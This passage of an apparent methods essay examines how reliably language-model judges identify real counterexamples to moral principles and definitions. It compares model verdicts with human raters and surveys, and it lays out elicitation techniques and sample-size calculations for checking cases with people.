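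These shares describe all accepted cases, but a program usually repairs the principle after the highest-scoring one. Choosing that case helps if the judge's scores rise with the share of people who reject the principle's verdict, because real counterexamples will then tend to score higher than cases that divide people. It doesn't help if the judge scores both kinds equally high. At a success rate between 5% and 22%, at most about two of ten repairs would respond to a real counterexample. The others would change the principle because of cases that divide people or cases where people agree with its verdict.

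### What philosophers made of a model's counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald provide the most direct evidence on how often people agree with a judge's acceptances. They took 60 counterexamples to definitions, all from early rounds of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs. The same model then judged them, as did five people: the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy. None of the five could see which round a case came from.

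A rater could accept a counterexample because the definition was too broad or too narrow, or reject it because the definition already handled the case correctly or because the case was confusing, unrealistic or beside the point. The model accepted 60% of the counterexamples, and the raters accepted 32% on average. The model and a rater disagreed in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those the model accepted a case that the rater rejected.

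The full comparison follows from these figures. The model accepted 36 of the 60 cases, which gives 180 comparisons at five per case. The raters rejected the case in 96 of these and accepted it in the other 84. The model rejected the other 24 cases, which gives 120 comparisons, and the raters accepted the case in 12 of them.

| | Rater accepted | Rater rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted (36 cases) | 84 | 96 |
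| Model rejected (24 cases) | 12 | 108 |

The raters therefore endorsed 84/180, or about 47%, of what the model accepted, and agreed with 90% of its rejections. A search uses the model's acceptances, which were much less reliable than its rejections.

At a required share of 0.8, at least four of the five raters must accept a case. With 84 acceptances in total, at most 21 of the model's 36 counterexamples could have met that standard. At least 15 were therefore false, and possibly more, depending on how the acceptances were distributed.

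The raters also disagreed with one another. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For pairs of raters it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and between the model and individual raters from 0.23 to 0.46. By this measure the model was as good as another colleague. But kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreements, and a colleague who accepts twice as many counterexamples would have a large effect on a search.

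One counterexample to a definition of "game" involved children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five raters said this was not a game. The model accepted the case, on the stated grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify such play as a game. In another case, accusing someone was defined as "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition covered it, and one found the definition ambiguous, so the case is split by a standard of 0.8 agreement.

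It isn't clear why the model leaned towards acceptance. It may have favoured the counterexamples because another copy of itself wrote them, and it may also have a general tendency to approve. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If moral judges share this tendency, asking whether a case is a good counterexample will produce more acceptances than asking for a verdict on the act and then comparing that verdict with the principle.

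Drucker and Mahowald also used the model to rate cases from later rounds. In runs that used only Claude Opus 4.5, the model accepted 69% of the first counterexamples, 42% to 50% of those in the next two rounds, and 17% to 30% of those in the sixth to tenth. In longer runs that alternated between three companies' models, the share fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds. Drucker and Mahowald treat these shares as upper limits on what people would accept, because the model accepted about twice as many cases as the raters did.

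One would expect this fall if early repairs fix the obvious faults and leave few real counterexamples to find. In the longer runs, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. The model's rating of their accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its rating of their conciseness dropped from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Letting the models see all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made little difference. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that many repairs responded to problems that did not exist, since their program revised the definition after every proposed case, valid or not.

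The study concerns concepts rather than moral principles. Whether make-believe is a game is a question about how to use a word, and the model might be more or less lenient on questions of right and wrong. The raters were few and had similar training, so their verdicts are closer to an expert standard than to public opinion, and untrained people might accept more or fewer of the cases. The study compared the model with people only in early rounds, where valid counterexamples were most common. If the model kept accepting invalid cases at a similar rate, fewer than 47% of the cases it accepted in later rounds were valid.

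### Counterexamples that the search never reports

A person can read a false counterexample in the program's output and object to it, but a missed counterexample doesn't appear there. Take the principle that an act that harms no one is not wrong, and let the reference population be the low-status group that Haidt and colleagues interviewed in Philadelphia. In one story, a family eats its dog. If rejecting the principle's verdict means wanting to stop or punish the family, *h* is 0.80, just enough for a counterexample. A judge that resembles the city's university students would score the story 0.10. The program would then discard the story along with hundreds of cases that do support the principle, and the results would not show that it was different from the others.

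Models are known to judge acts like this poorly. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) compared models that read both pictures and text with an earlier survey of people. The people surveyed rated violations of sanctity, or purity, as more wrong than any other kind, with an average of 2.81 on a scale from 0 to 4, and about 89% called them wrong. Most of the models did worst on these violations. Those models are now old, but Kirgis found in 2025 that newer ones also rated purity violations less harshly than Americans did.

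Such a case can also be lost before or after the judge scores it. The generator has to write it first, and if the generator's output reflects the same people's intuitions as the judge's, it may seldom include an act that would trouble anyone else. If the program shows the generator earlier scores, a low score for the dog story may also lead it to write fewer cases about food and the treatment of the dead. Even if the judge accepts the case, the program may select a higher-scoring one that round, and the repair that follows may change the principle in a way unrelated to the complaint.

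Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate cases are counterexamples for a particular group, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of accepting each of the 20. On average, the program would find one of them. The chance that it finds none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice the cases are alike, so the judge would probably make the same mistake on all 20, and the chance of finding none would be higher. If the program found none, the researcher would report that the principle had survived 1,000 attempts to refute it.

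The model may miss more counterexamples than its comparison with philosophers suggests. The philosophers accepted only 10% of the cases the model rejected, but that figure covers only the misses they could catch themselves. If the model and the philosophers both have intuitions like those of educated people in rich countries, they will overlook the same cases. Showing people only the winning cases would not reveal the missed counterexamples, because those are among the discarded cases.

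### Cases that resemble other cases

A generator can raise a case's score without changing anything that people care about. If it writes ten versions of one split case, the wording may affect the judge's score at random. Choosing the highest-scoring version then overrates the case, just as choosing the best of ten different cases would. Choosing the highest score can mislead even without random variation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate on ordinary data but wrong where data are scarce, and the option that looks best lies in that region. The model predicts that this option's result will be comparable to the best possible one, but the real result is zero. For a judge that learned from ordinary moral stories, that region would consist of strange cases.

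In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested models on cases of this kind. They changed the meaning of 30 scenarios from the 2023 comparison by altering a few words of each, sometimes a single letter. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

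| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |

Rewording the scenarios moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. The ratings of Centaur, a model trained on about ten million answers from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25 points, hardly more than those of the general model it was built on. Schröder and colleagues concluded that the models respond to how similar the words are rather than to what they mean.

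A search would wrongly select the shaved elder as a strong counterexample to the principle about harmless acts. The principle implies that shaving him is not wrong, and people on average roughly agree, but GPT-4o-mini's rating is close to the lowest possible, so the case would rank above almost any real counterexample. The prisoners case could produce the opposite error, because a search testing the principle that it is always good to help free a prisoner would discard it even though people on average disapproved. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93, though, so they may have been too divided for the case to count as a counterexample.

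Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 that many of the reworded items make little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, a person closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. When people rated how confusing the items were, the reworded ones averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for a new set of 72 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues reworded themselves. People's moral judgments also varied most on the confusing items.

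In their analysis, models were 1.08 points further from people on Schröder and colleagues' reworded items than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, and also adjusting for the spread in people's ratings reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. In their own reworded scenarios, they varied the harm, the help, the victim's vulnerability and the person's intention, and the models' correlations with people were between 0.89 and 0.95.

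The reply is convincing about mosquitoes but less so about the items on rats and prisoners, which are easy to understand. With only 30 pairs of items, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the gap may have disappeared or be as large as before. The second adjustment is also questionable for a search. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that people's ratings can vary because an item is confusing or because people really disagree. Removing the effect of disagreement makes sense in a test of whether a model understands language, but a search has to deal with cases on which people disagree. In Dillion and colleagues' data, the models' errors grew by about one point for every extra point in the standard deviation of people's ratings.

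Both studies suggest that a search should avoid strange cases. If Schröder and colleagues are right, the judge will misread them. If Dillion and colleagues are right, people have no stable verdicts for the judge to match, so the cases cannot count against the principle, whatever their scores. In the reply, GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario had a correlation of 0.81 with people's actual ratings, so a program could partly address the problem by removing the most confusing cases before judging the rest.

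### Details that should not matter

A clear case can still contain irrelevant detail. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed the texts and pictures before unrelated moral scenarios and measured how much the models' answers changed.

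In ambiguous dilemmas, the texts changed the probability of a model's choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. The effect was usually smaller where one option was clearly right, but unpleasant texts still lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing that option by about 30 points. The largest effect was on verdicts about everyday acts, where an unpleasant text in the instructions raised a small Gemma model's probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points.

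A search rewards errors in that direction. Suppose a judge gives the dog story a score of 0.60, and the generator tries a version in which the street smells of rotting rubbish. If the score rises to 0.85, the program will choose the new version, although the smell has no bearing on what the family did. The next cases may contain more unpleasant detail because it raised the score. If the model that rewrites the principle mistakes the smell for the reason behind the verdict, the repaired principle could even mention it.

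Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and for some models it made the effect larger. Shaw and colleagues tested written reasoning in one model, and it did not help much. But most of their models were small, and the effects on GPT-4.1, the largest, were consistently weaker. On long disputes from Reddit, the direction of the effects varied between models, so they would be harder for a generator to exploit.

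Irrelevant detail can slightly affect people's moral judgments too. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), people rated someone who watched television instead of attending an optional work event. As the grammar of the sentence got worse, their average moral rating fell from 0.59 to −0.75. Their rating of the grammar itself fell from 8.76 to −7.07, so the effect on the moral rating was small by comparison. During a search, the generator can use any difference between the judge's reaction and people's to raise *m* without raising *h*.

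Length may be another such difference. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that models treat longer definitions and counterexamples as better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a measure of bias towards answers padded with harmless filler fell from 0.55 for a very small model to about 0.13 for the strongest models. A search has fewer errors to exploit when the judge is better, but it will still tend to find the errors that remain.

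A judge can give the wrong weight to added details that ought to change the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, modified dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to achieve some good. They spelled out the benefit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the person in need a relative. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to endorse breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. For most models, the stated benefit had the largest effect. In a smaller survey of 132 people, the relationship had the largest effect (12 points), followed by the suffering (11) and the benefit (8), though this order is uncertain because the survey used only 20 dilemmas.

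Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their judgments as people did when the dilemmas changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's preference on half of the original dilemmas. The correlation between its shifts and theirs was 0.40 when the benefit was spelled out but only 0.09 when the person in need became a relative. Testing a judge on fixed cases would not reveal this mismatch, which matters in a search because the generator produces new cases largely by making such changes.

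One judge can then make both kinds of error on two versions of the same story. Suppose a search tests the principle that smuggling illegal medicine is always wrong, but 70% of people think smuggling it for a dying stranger is acceptable. The table uses invented shifts about as large as those Sauter and Schirmer found.

| Version | People who reject the principle's verdict | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
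| Dying stranger | 70% | 0.70 |
| Dying stranger, with the benefit spelled out | 78% | 0.82 |
| Smuggler's own child | 82% | 0.76 |

At a required share of 0.8, only the story about the child is a counterexample, but the program discards it and reports the story about the stranger. The repaired principle might then allow smuggling whenever the benefit is large enough, even though most people changed their minds because a parent was saving a child.

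## How to get disagreement out of a model and check it with people

A search for counterexamples goes wrong mostly on cases that divide people, because the judge tends to give a firm verdict on those too. One remedy is to ask the judge how many people would give each verdict, instead of asking for its own. This takes little effort and usually predicts disagreement better than repeated sampling or personas. But the estimates are still too rough to establish a counterexample, so people have to judge any case that a repair depends on.

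### Asking for shares instead of verdicts

A distributional question about the dog story might be, "If 1,000 adults in Recife read this story, what percentage would say the family did something wrong?" The model answers once, with a percentage. Repeated sampling, by contrast, works only if the model's answers vary the way people's do.

A model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to produce answers that follow it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models a biased coin's probability of heads and had them simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" as the next piece of text were far from the stated odds. The models came much closer when they wrote the odds down or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

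The team then tested five models on the opinions of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. They measured error by total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *p̂*ₖ|,

where *p*ₖ is the real share of people who choose option *k* and *p̂*ₖ is the model's estimate. It equals the fraction of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. If 55% of people condemn an act and the model's estimate is 80%, TV is 0.25.

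GPT-4's average distance was 0.23 when it stated the shares, 0.28 when it wrote 30 sample answers, and 0.55 when the team read the shares off its internal probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have given a distance of 0.36. Some of the error in the 30 answers comes from chance, since 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by about 0.12.

Repeated sampling does have an advantage in predicting the majority's answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared stated shares with ten repeated answers in 120 settings, using data on hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. On items that had divided people, stated shares were closer to the real shares in 98% of settings. But they were better at predicting the majority's answer in only 28%. A search can therefore use repeated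 answers to predict the majority and stated shares to estimate its size.

### Five methods on moral scenarios

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (2026) is the most direct test on moral judgments. Dillion, Liu and colleagues tried five ways of getting a model to give a distribution over nine ratings, from −4 to +4, for each of the 144 scenarios that 727 Americans had rated on the same scale.

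1. Repeated sampling: the model rates the scenario 500 times.
2. Proportions: the model estimates the share of people who would choose each rating.
3. Mean and spread: the model estimates the average rating and the standard deviation, and the researchers draw a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale.
4. Expanded: the model also estimates how lopsided the ratings are, how many are extreme, and whether they have two peaks.
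5. Hybrid: the researchers average the distributions from the second and third methods.

The table gives the total variation distance from people's ratings, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and spread | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Expanded | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
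| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Repeated sampling did worst for every model. The best method was mean and spread for GPT-3.5 and Qwen, the hybrid for GPT-4o-mini, and proportions or the hybrid for GPT-5. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. The ranking depends somewhat on the metric. By earth mover's distance, which measures how far along the scale each answer has to move, the expanded method was best for Qwen, and mean and spread was slightly better than the hybrid for GPT-4o-mini.

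A mean and spread describe a divided population poorly. If half of a population rates an act −3 and the other half +3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. A bell curve with those values gets the share of negative ratings roughly right, but it shows many undecided people near 0 when there are actually two opposed groups and nobody in between.

The comparison is also a little unfair to repeated sampling, because that prompt asked for the model's own rating while the others asked about people. A second test avoids this problem, using International Social Survey Programme data on family life and gender roles from 32 countries. For each of the 36 main questions, Dillion and colleagues told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, and repeated this 500 times. Repeated sampling still did worst. For all countries combined, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated sampling,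 0.17 with the hybrid and 0.13 with proportions. Llama 3.3 70B's distances were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.24, and personas scored 0.37. Within single countries, measured by earth mover's distance, the hybrid was best in 21 of the 32 for GPT-4.1 and in 26 for Llama.

GPT-5's best score on the moral scenarios, a total variation distance of 0.27, is still a large error. Total variation distance is the largest possible error in the estimated share of people who give any particular set of answers. GPT-5's estimate of the share who rate an act below 0 could therefore be off by as much as 27 percentage points, though it will usually be closer. For example, an estimate of 80% does not show that the real share is above 75%.

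### Countries, individuals and the model's confidence

Accuracy varied a good deal between countries. GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answer had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.50 points in the United States and 0.92 in Japan. Llama's estimates were closest in India and South Africa, with the United States third. A researcher therefore can't assume a model will do best in Western countries, or that two models will do well in the same ones.

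The persona test used 16,000 real participants. Llama received each person's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area, and answered the 36 questions as that person. Its answers correlated at 0.28 with the person's own, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation. South Africa and India were among the countries where the personas did worst, although Llama's estimates of the national averages were best there. A model's accuracy on a country's average is a poor guide to how well it can predict individuals in that country.

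For a search, the most useful result may be that models can partly predict which scenarios divide people. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the actual values, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. If both quantities were normally distributed, GPT-5 would give above-average estimates to about 68% of the scenarios that divide people more than average, versus 50% by chance.

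The models' confidence was much less useful. Dillion and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its moral rating, then compared that confidence with the rating's distance from the human average. GPT-5's confidence was almost unrelated to this distance (correlation −0.02), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its rating was further off (0.20). GPT-5's confidence did fall on scenarios where people disagreed (−0.44), so it seems to reflect how contested a case is rather than how accurate the rating is. A program that skipped the human check whenever the model was confident would miss the model's errors on cases where people agree.

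### How accurate stated shares are on other benchmarks

An error of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Meister and colleagues asked people to guess how others had answered the same questions. The average distance between their guesses and the actual answers was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4 on those questions. The model did somewhat better than people, but people's guesses are not an acceptable substitute for a survey.

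*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets and tested 45 models. A model scores 100 if the share it gives each answer option exactly matches the share of people who chose it, and 0 if its shares are no closer to people's than equal shares for every option. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. Scores were lower for choices in moral dilemmas than for ordinary opinion questions.

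In the same study, Hu and colleagues found a possible reason split cases are so difficult. They compared 13 models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. This training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but lowered them on the most divided ones. The effect switched from positive to negative at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24, so the training helps on cases that would meet a three-quarters standard and hurts on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the team read shares off the earlier models' internal probabilities but asked the later models to state them.

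Letting a model reason at length does not reliably help it represent disagreement. Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason on problems with one correct answer did worse than comparable models on divisive items in 82% of settings. Asking ordinary models to think step by step usually helped, however. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning had almost no effect. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares models with people's purchasing decisions, suggests that written reasoning commits a model to a single justification, which narrows its answers.

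In Meister and colleagues' tests, most models estimated a group's opinions better when the prompt included the group's real distributions of answers to five similar questions than when it only named the group. A researcher who has already surveyed people about some cases can put those results in the prompt for the next ones. Scores also rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' data, so the newest models may do better than any of these. A researcher can confirm that only by comparing the newest models' estimates with people's verdicts.

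### Building the answer from people's reasons

Russo and colleagues, who measured the gap between models and Reddit users, propose a different method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, to reproduce the reasons people disagree.

1. A classifier extracts the values mentioned in people's written reasons, which the researchers group into their 60 kinds.
2. They count how often each value appears. Write *G*₀ for the resulting list of frequencies.
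3. For each topic, such as family or work, they fit a separate list *G*ₜ ~ Dirichlet(*αG*₀), with *α* = 10.
4. For each dilemma, they draw as many value profiles from the topic's list as there are human judgments. A profile might consist of three values with weights that add up to 1.
5. They put one profile in each prompt, and the model gives a verdict and a reason based on it.
6. The share of "acceptable" answers is the estimate of the human share.

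The Dirichlet distribution in the third step generates lists of proportions that add to 1. The lists average to *G*₀, and a larger *α* keeps them closer to it. If a value has a frequency of *g* in *G*₀, its standard deviation across lists is √[*g*(1 − *g*)/(*α* + 1)]. A value with a frequency of 5.5% has a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, so the method allows topics to differ widely.

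For a dilemma about refusing to lend money to a brother, one value profile might be 50% care, 30% family and 20% generosity, and another 60% autonomy, 25% honesty and 15% responsibility. The model would probably condemn the refusal more often with the first profile. This variation comes from the difference in values, whereas a higher temperature only adds randomness. The reasons could also help a search rewrite the principle.

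Russo and colleagues report that the average gap between the model's share and people's fell to 8 percentage points, from 22 for a panel of models, an improvement of 64.3%. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles based on the few broad categories in moral foundations theory brought no improvement.

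These results may overstate how well the method works. Each dilemma has so few judgments that even a judge that predicted the true shares exactly would be off by about 8 points on average by chance, and by about 10 on the most divided dilemmas. The method seems to match this perfect judge overall and to beat it on the most divided dilemmas. *G*₀ also came from all the reasons in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas in the test. A trial on new dilemmas, with reasons from other people, would show how much of the improvement is real.

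The method also depends on human data that most researchers lack. Getting verdicts from Recife would require collecting reasons there, on topics close to those the search explores. Few forum posts cover topics such as families eating their dogs. A distributional question needs no such data, but the team did not include one in its comparison.

### Sending people the right cases

A distributional question often gives a result that conflicts with the judge's own verdict, and a search can use this conflict. The program requests the judge's own verdict many times, and *q* is the share of "wrong" answers. The judge's estimate of the share of people who would answer "wrong" is *ŝ*. The program computes |*q* − *ŝ*| for each case. These invented cases all test the principle that harmless acts are never wrong.

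| Case | *q* | *ŝ* | Difference | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 92% | 6 points | Ask people before repairing the principle |
| B | 98% | 55% | 43 points | Ask people, because the case may be split |
| C | 3% | 45% | 42 points | Ask people, because the judge may have missed a counterexample |
| D | 3% | 5% | 2 points | Set aside, with a chance of a random check |

An ordinary search would repair the principle after either A or B and discard both C and D. The difference picks out B and C, where the judge's verdict is one-sided but its estimate of disagreement is high. The program could discard B as a split case, but *ŝ* can be wrong by 20 points or more, and B would be a real counterexample if 80% of people condemned the act.

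*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think a program can learn to recognise divisive items. In two datasets, several people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and their preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Models trained to predict a single score for each answer favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Models trained to predict a range of scores were better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another field, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models were less certain about questions on which three human readers disagreed. An "unsure" option may therefore add a little information to *q*.

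Machidon and colleagues found that leading models resemble one another more than people resemble one another, so a second model is a poor substitute for people at this step.

### How many people to ask

The choice of rule makes a large difference in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate cases, where only 22% of those the judge accepted were real counterexamples. Suppose the program now accepts a case only if *ŝ* is also high, and that this new rule accepts 80% of the real counterexamples, 10% of the split cases and 1% of the rest. The program then shows each accepted case to 30 people and keeps it if at least 21 reject the principle's verdict.

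| Kind of case | Number | Accepted by the rule | Kept after asking 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real counterexample | 50 | 40 | 37.6 |
| Split | 250 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Supports the principle | 700 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 72 | 38.1 |

With the rule alone, 40 of 72 acceptances are correct, or about 56%. The rule misses ten real counterexamples, compared with 2.5 under the old rule, but it accepts 25 split cases instead of 150. Asking people then raises the share of correct acceptances to about 99%. This takes 2,160 human verdicts, compared with 30,000 if people saw every case.

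The last column assumes that 80% of people reject the principle's verdict in a real counterexample, 50% in a split case and 10% in the others. If a share *s* of the population rejects the verdict, the chance that at least 21 of 30 people do is

P(*X* ≥ 21) = Σ C(30, *k*) *s*ᵏ(1 − *s*)³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 21 to 30.

The chance that a case passes is 94% for *s* = 0.8, 59% for *s* = 0.7, 18% for *s* = 0.6 and 2% for *s* = 0.5. If 70% of people rejected the verdict in each of the 25 split cases, about 15 of those cases would pass, and the share of accepted cases that are correct would fall to 72%. With thirty people, we can tell a counterexample from an even split but not from a case that narrowly misses the standard.

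Requiring 24 of the 30, which is exactly 80%, would keep out more of these near misses, but only 61% of cases with a real share of 80% would pass. A larger sample works better. If the program asks 200 people and requires 150, about 97% of cases with a real share of 80% pass, and about 7% of those with a real share of 70% do.

With a lower cut-off, more evenly split cases are wrongly counted as preferences. When comparing models with people, Sauter and Schirmer counted a share above 60% as a preference and a share between 40% and 60% as ambiguous. With 30 people, a share above 60% means at least 19, and 10% of evenly split cases would reach that by chance.

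People have to judge the case before the program repairs the principle. The researcher should also report the share from a second group of people, because selection inflates the first group's share on average, just as it inflates the judge's highest score.

### What a pooled share hides

A case can pass even though most members of some group accept the principle's verdict. Suppose that 90% of people in four-fifths of a population reject the verdict, but only 40% of the rest do. The overall share is

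0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80.

The case meets an 80% standard, yet 60% of the smaller group sees nothing wrong with what the principle implies. If the program repairs the principle, the new version will fit the larger group better and the smaller group worse.

A sample of 30 would contain about six members of the smaller group. Even though only 40% of that group reject the verdict, there is an 18% chance that at least four of the six would. The researcher should therefore recruit a fixed number from each group and weight the results by the groups' real sizes. Thirty people per group would be enough to reveal a difference this large, since a group with a 40% share would reach 21 of 30 only about once in 1,000 times. To estimate a group's share to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the researcher needs up to

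*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 97

people from that group.

When every group has to pass, one may fail by chance. If the real share is 80% in each of five groups, all five samples of 30 will reach 21 only 73% of the time (0.94⁵). The risk grows with the number of groups, so the researcher should choose them before seeing the answers. In Brazil and Philadelphia, social class mattered more than city for most of the verdicts on harmless acts, so education or occupation is an obvious way to group people.

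A model can't supply the missing shares. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark of simulated survey respondents, asking for probabilities instead of single answers brought the overall distribution much closer to people's. On American questions, the error fell from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models still exaggerated how much people's opinions depend on their group. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they asked about people with a given level of religious practice, by 9.9 points on their scale, compared with 1.2 when they asked about men or women. They had picked questions on which groups differ, so the drop may be smaller on other questions, but groups probably also differ on moral cases about food, sex and the dead.

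### Checking the cases the program rejected

The rule above rejects 928 of the 1,000 cases, including ten real counterexamples. Looking for a large difference between *q* and *ŝ* will recover some of these ten, but not those where both are wrong. For example, if the judge gave the dog story a *q* of 5% and an *ŝ* of 12%, the difference would be too small to recover it.

Only a random sample of rejected cases can show how often this happens. If the researcher shows people 100 of the 928, the chance of including none of the ten is about 32%, so finding none proves little. With 300 cases, the chance falls to 2%. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no counterexample, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 100 cases that is 3%, or about 28 missed counterexamples among the 928.

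The people who judge the sample must include the groups whose views the model predicts poorly. Otherwise they may overlook the same cases as the judge. Even a panel that includes these groups will produce false alarms. About 24 of 100 rejected cases would divide people. If 60% of people reject the principle's verdict in each of those, about four would get at least 21 rejections from 30 people by chance, compared with one real counterexample. Any case that reaches 21 needs a second, larger sample of people before the researcher counts it as a miss.

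### What to report

A report of a counterexample should state the population, the standard, how the researcher recruited participants, how many took part, and what share of each group rejected the verdict.

It should also give the language, and whether it was the participants' native one, since people were more willing to push the man in Footbridge when they read it in a foreign language. The exact wording of the case and the question matters too. For example, many Philadelphia students called a harmless act wrong but would not have interfered with it. Wording also affects models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas and nearly 30,000 altered versions, and found that verdicts changed most easily on ambiguous dilemmas. If the program tried ten wordings and kept the one with the highest score, readers need to know that, along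 with how many candidate cases it searched and what the random check of rejected cases found.

In an invented example, 100 adults in Recife with a university education and 100 without one read the dog story in Portuguese, their native language. In the first group, 58% say the family did something wrong, compared with 84% in the second. If 30% of the city's adults have a university education, the weighted share is 76%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 82%. The story narrowly meets a three-quarters standard for the city as a whole but is a split case among its graduates. Because the interval extends below 75%, the true citywide share may fall short of the standard.
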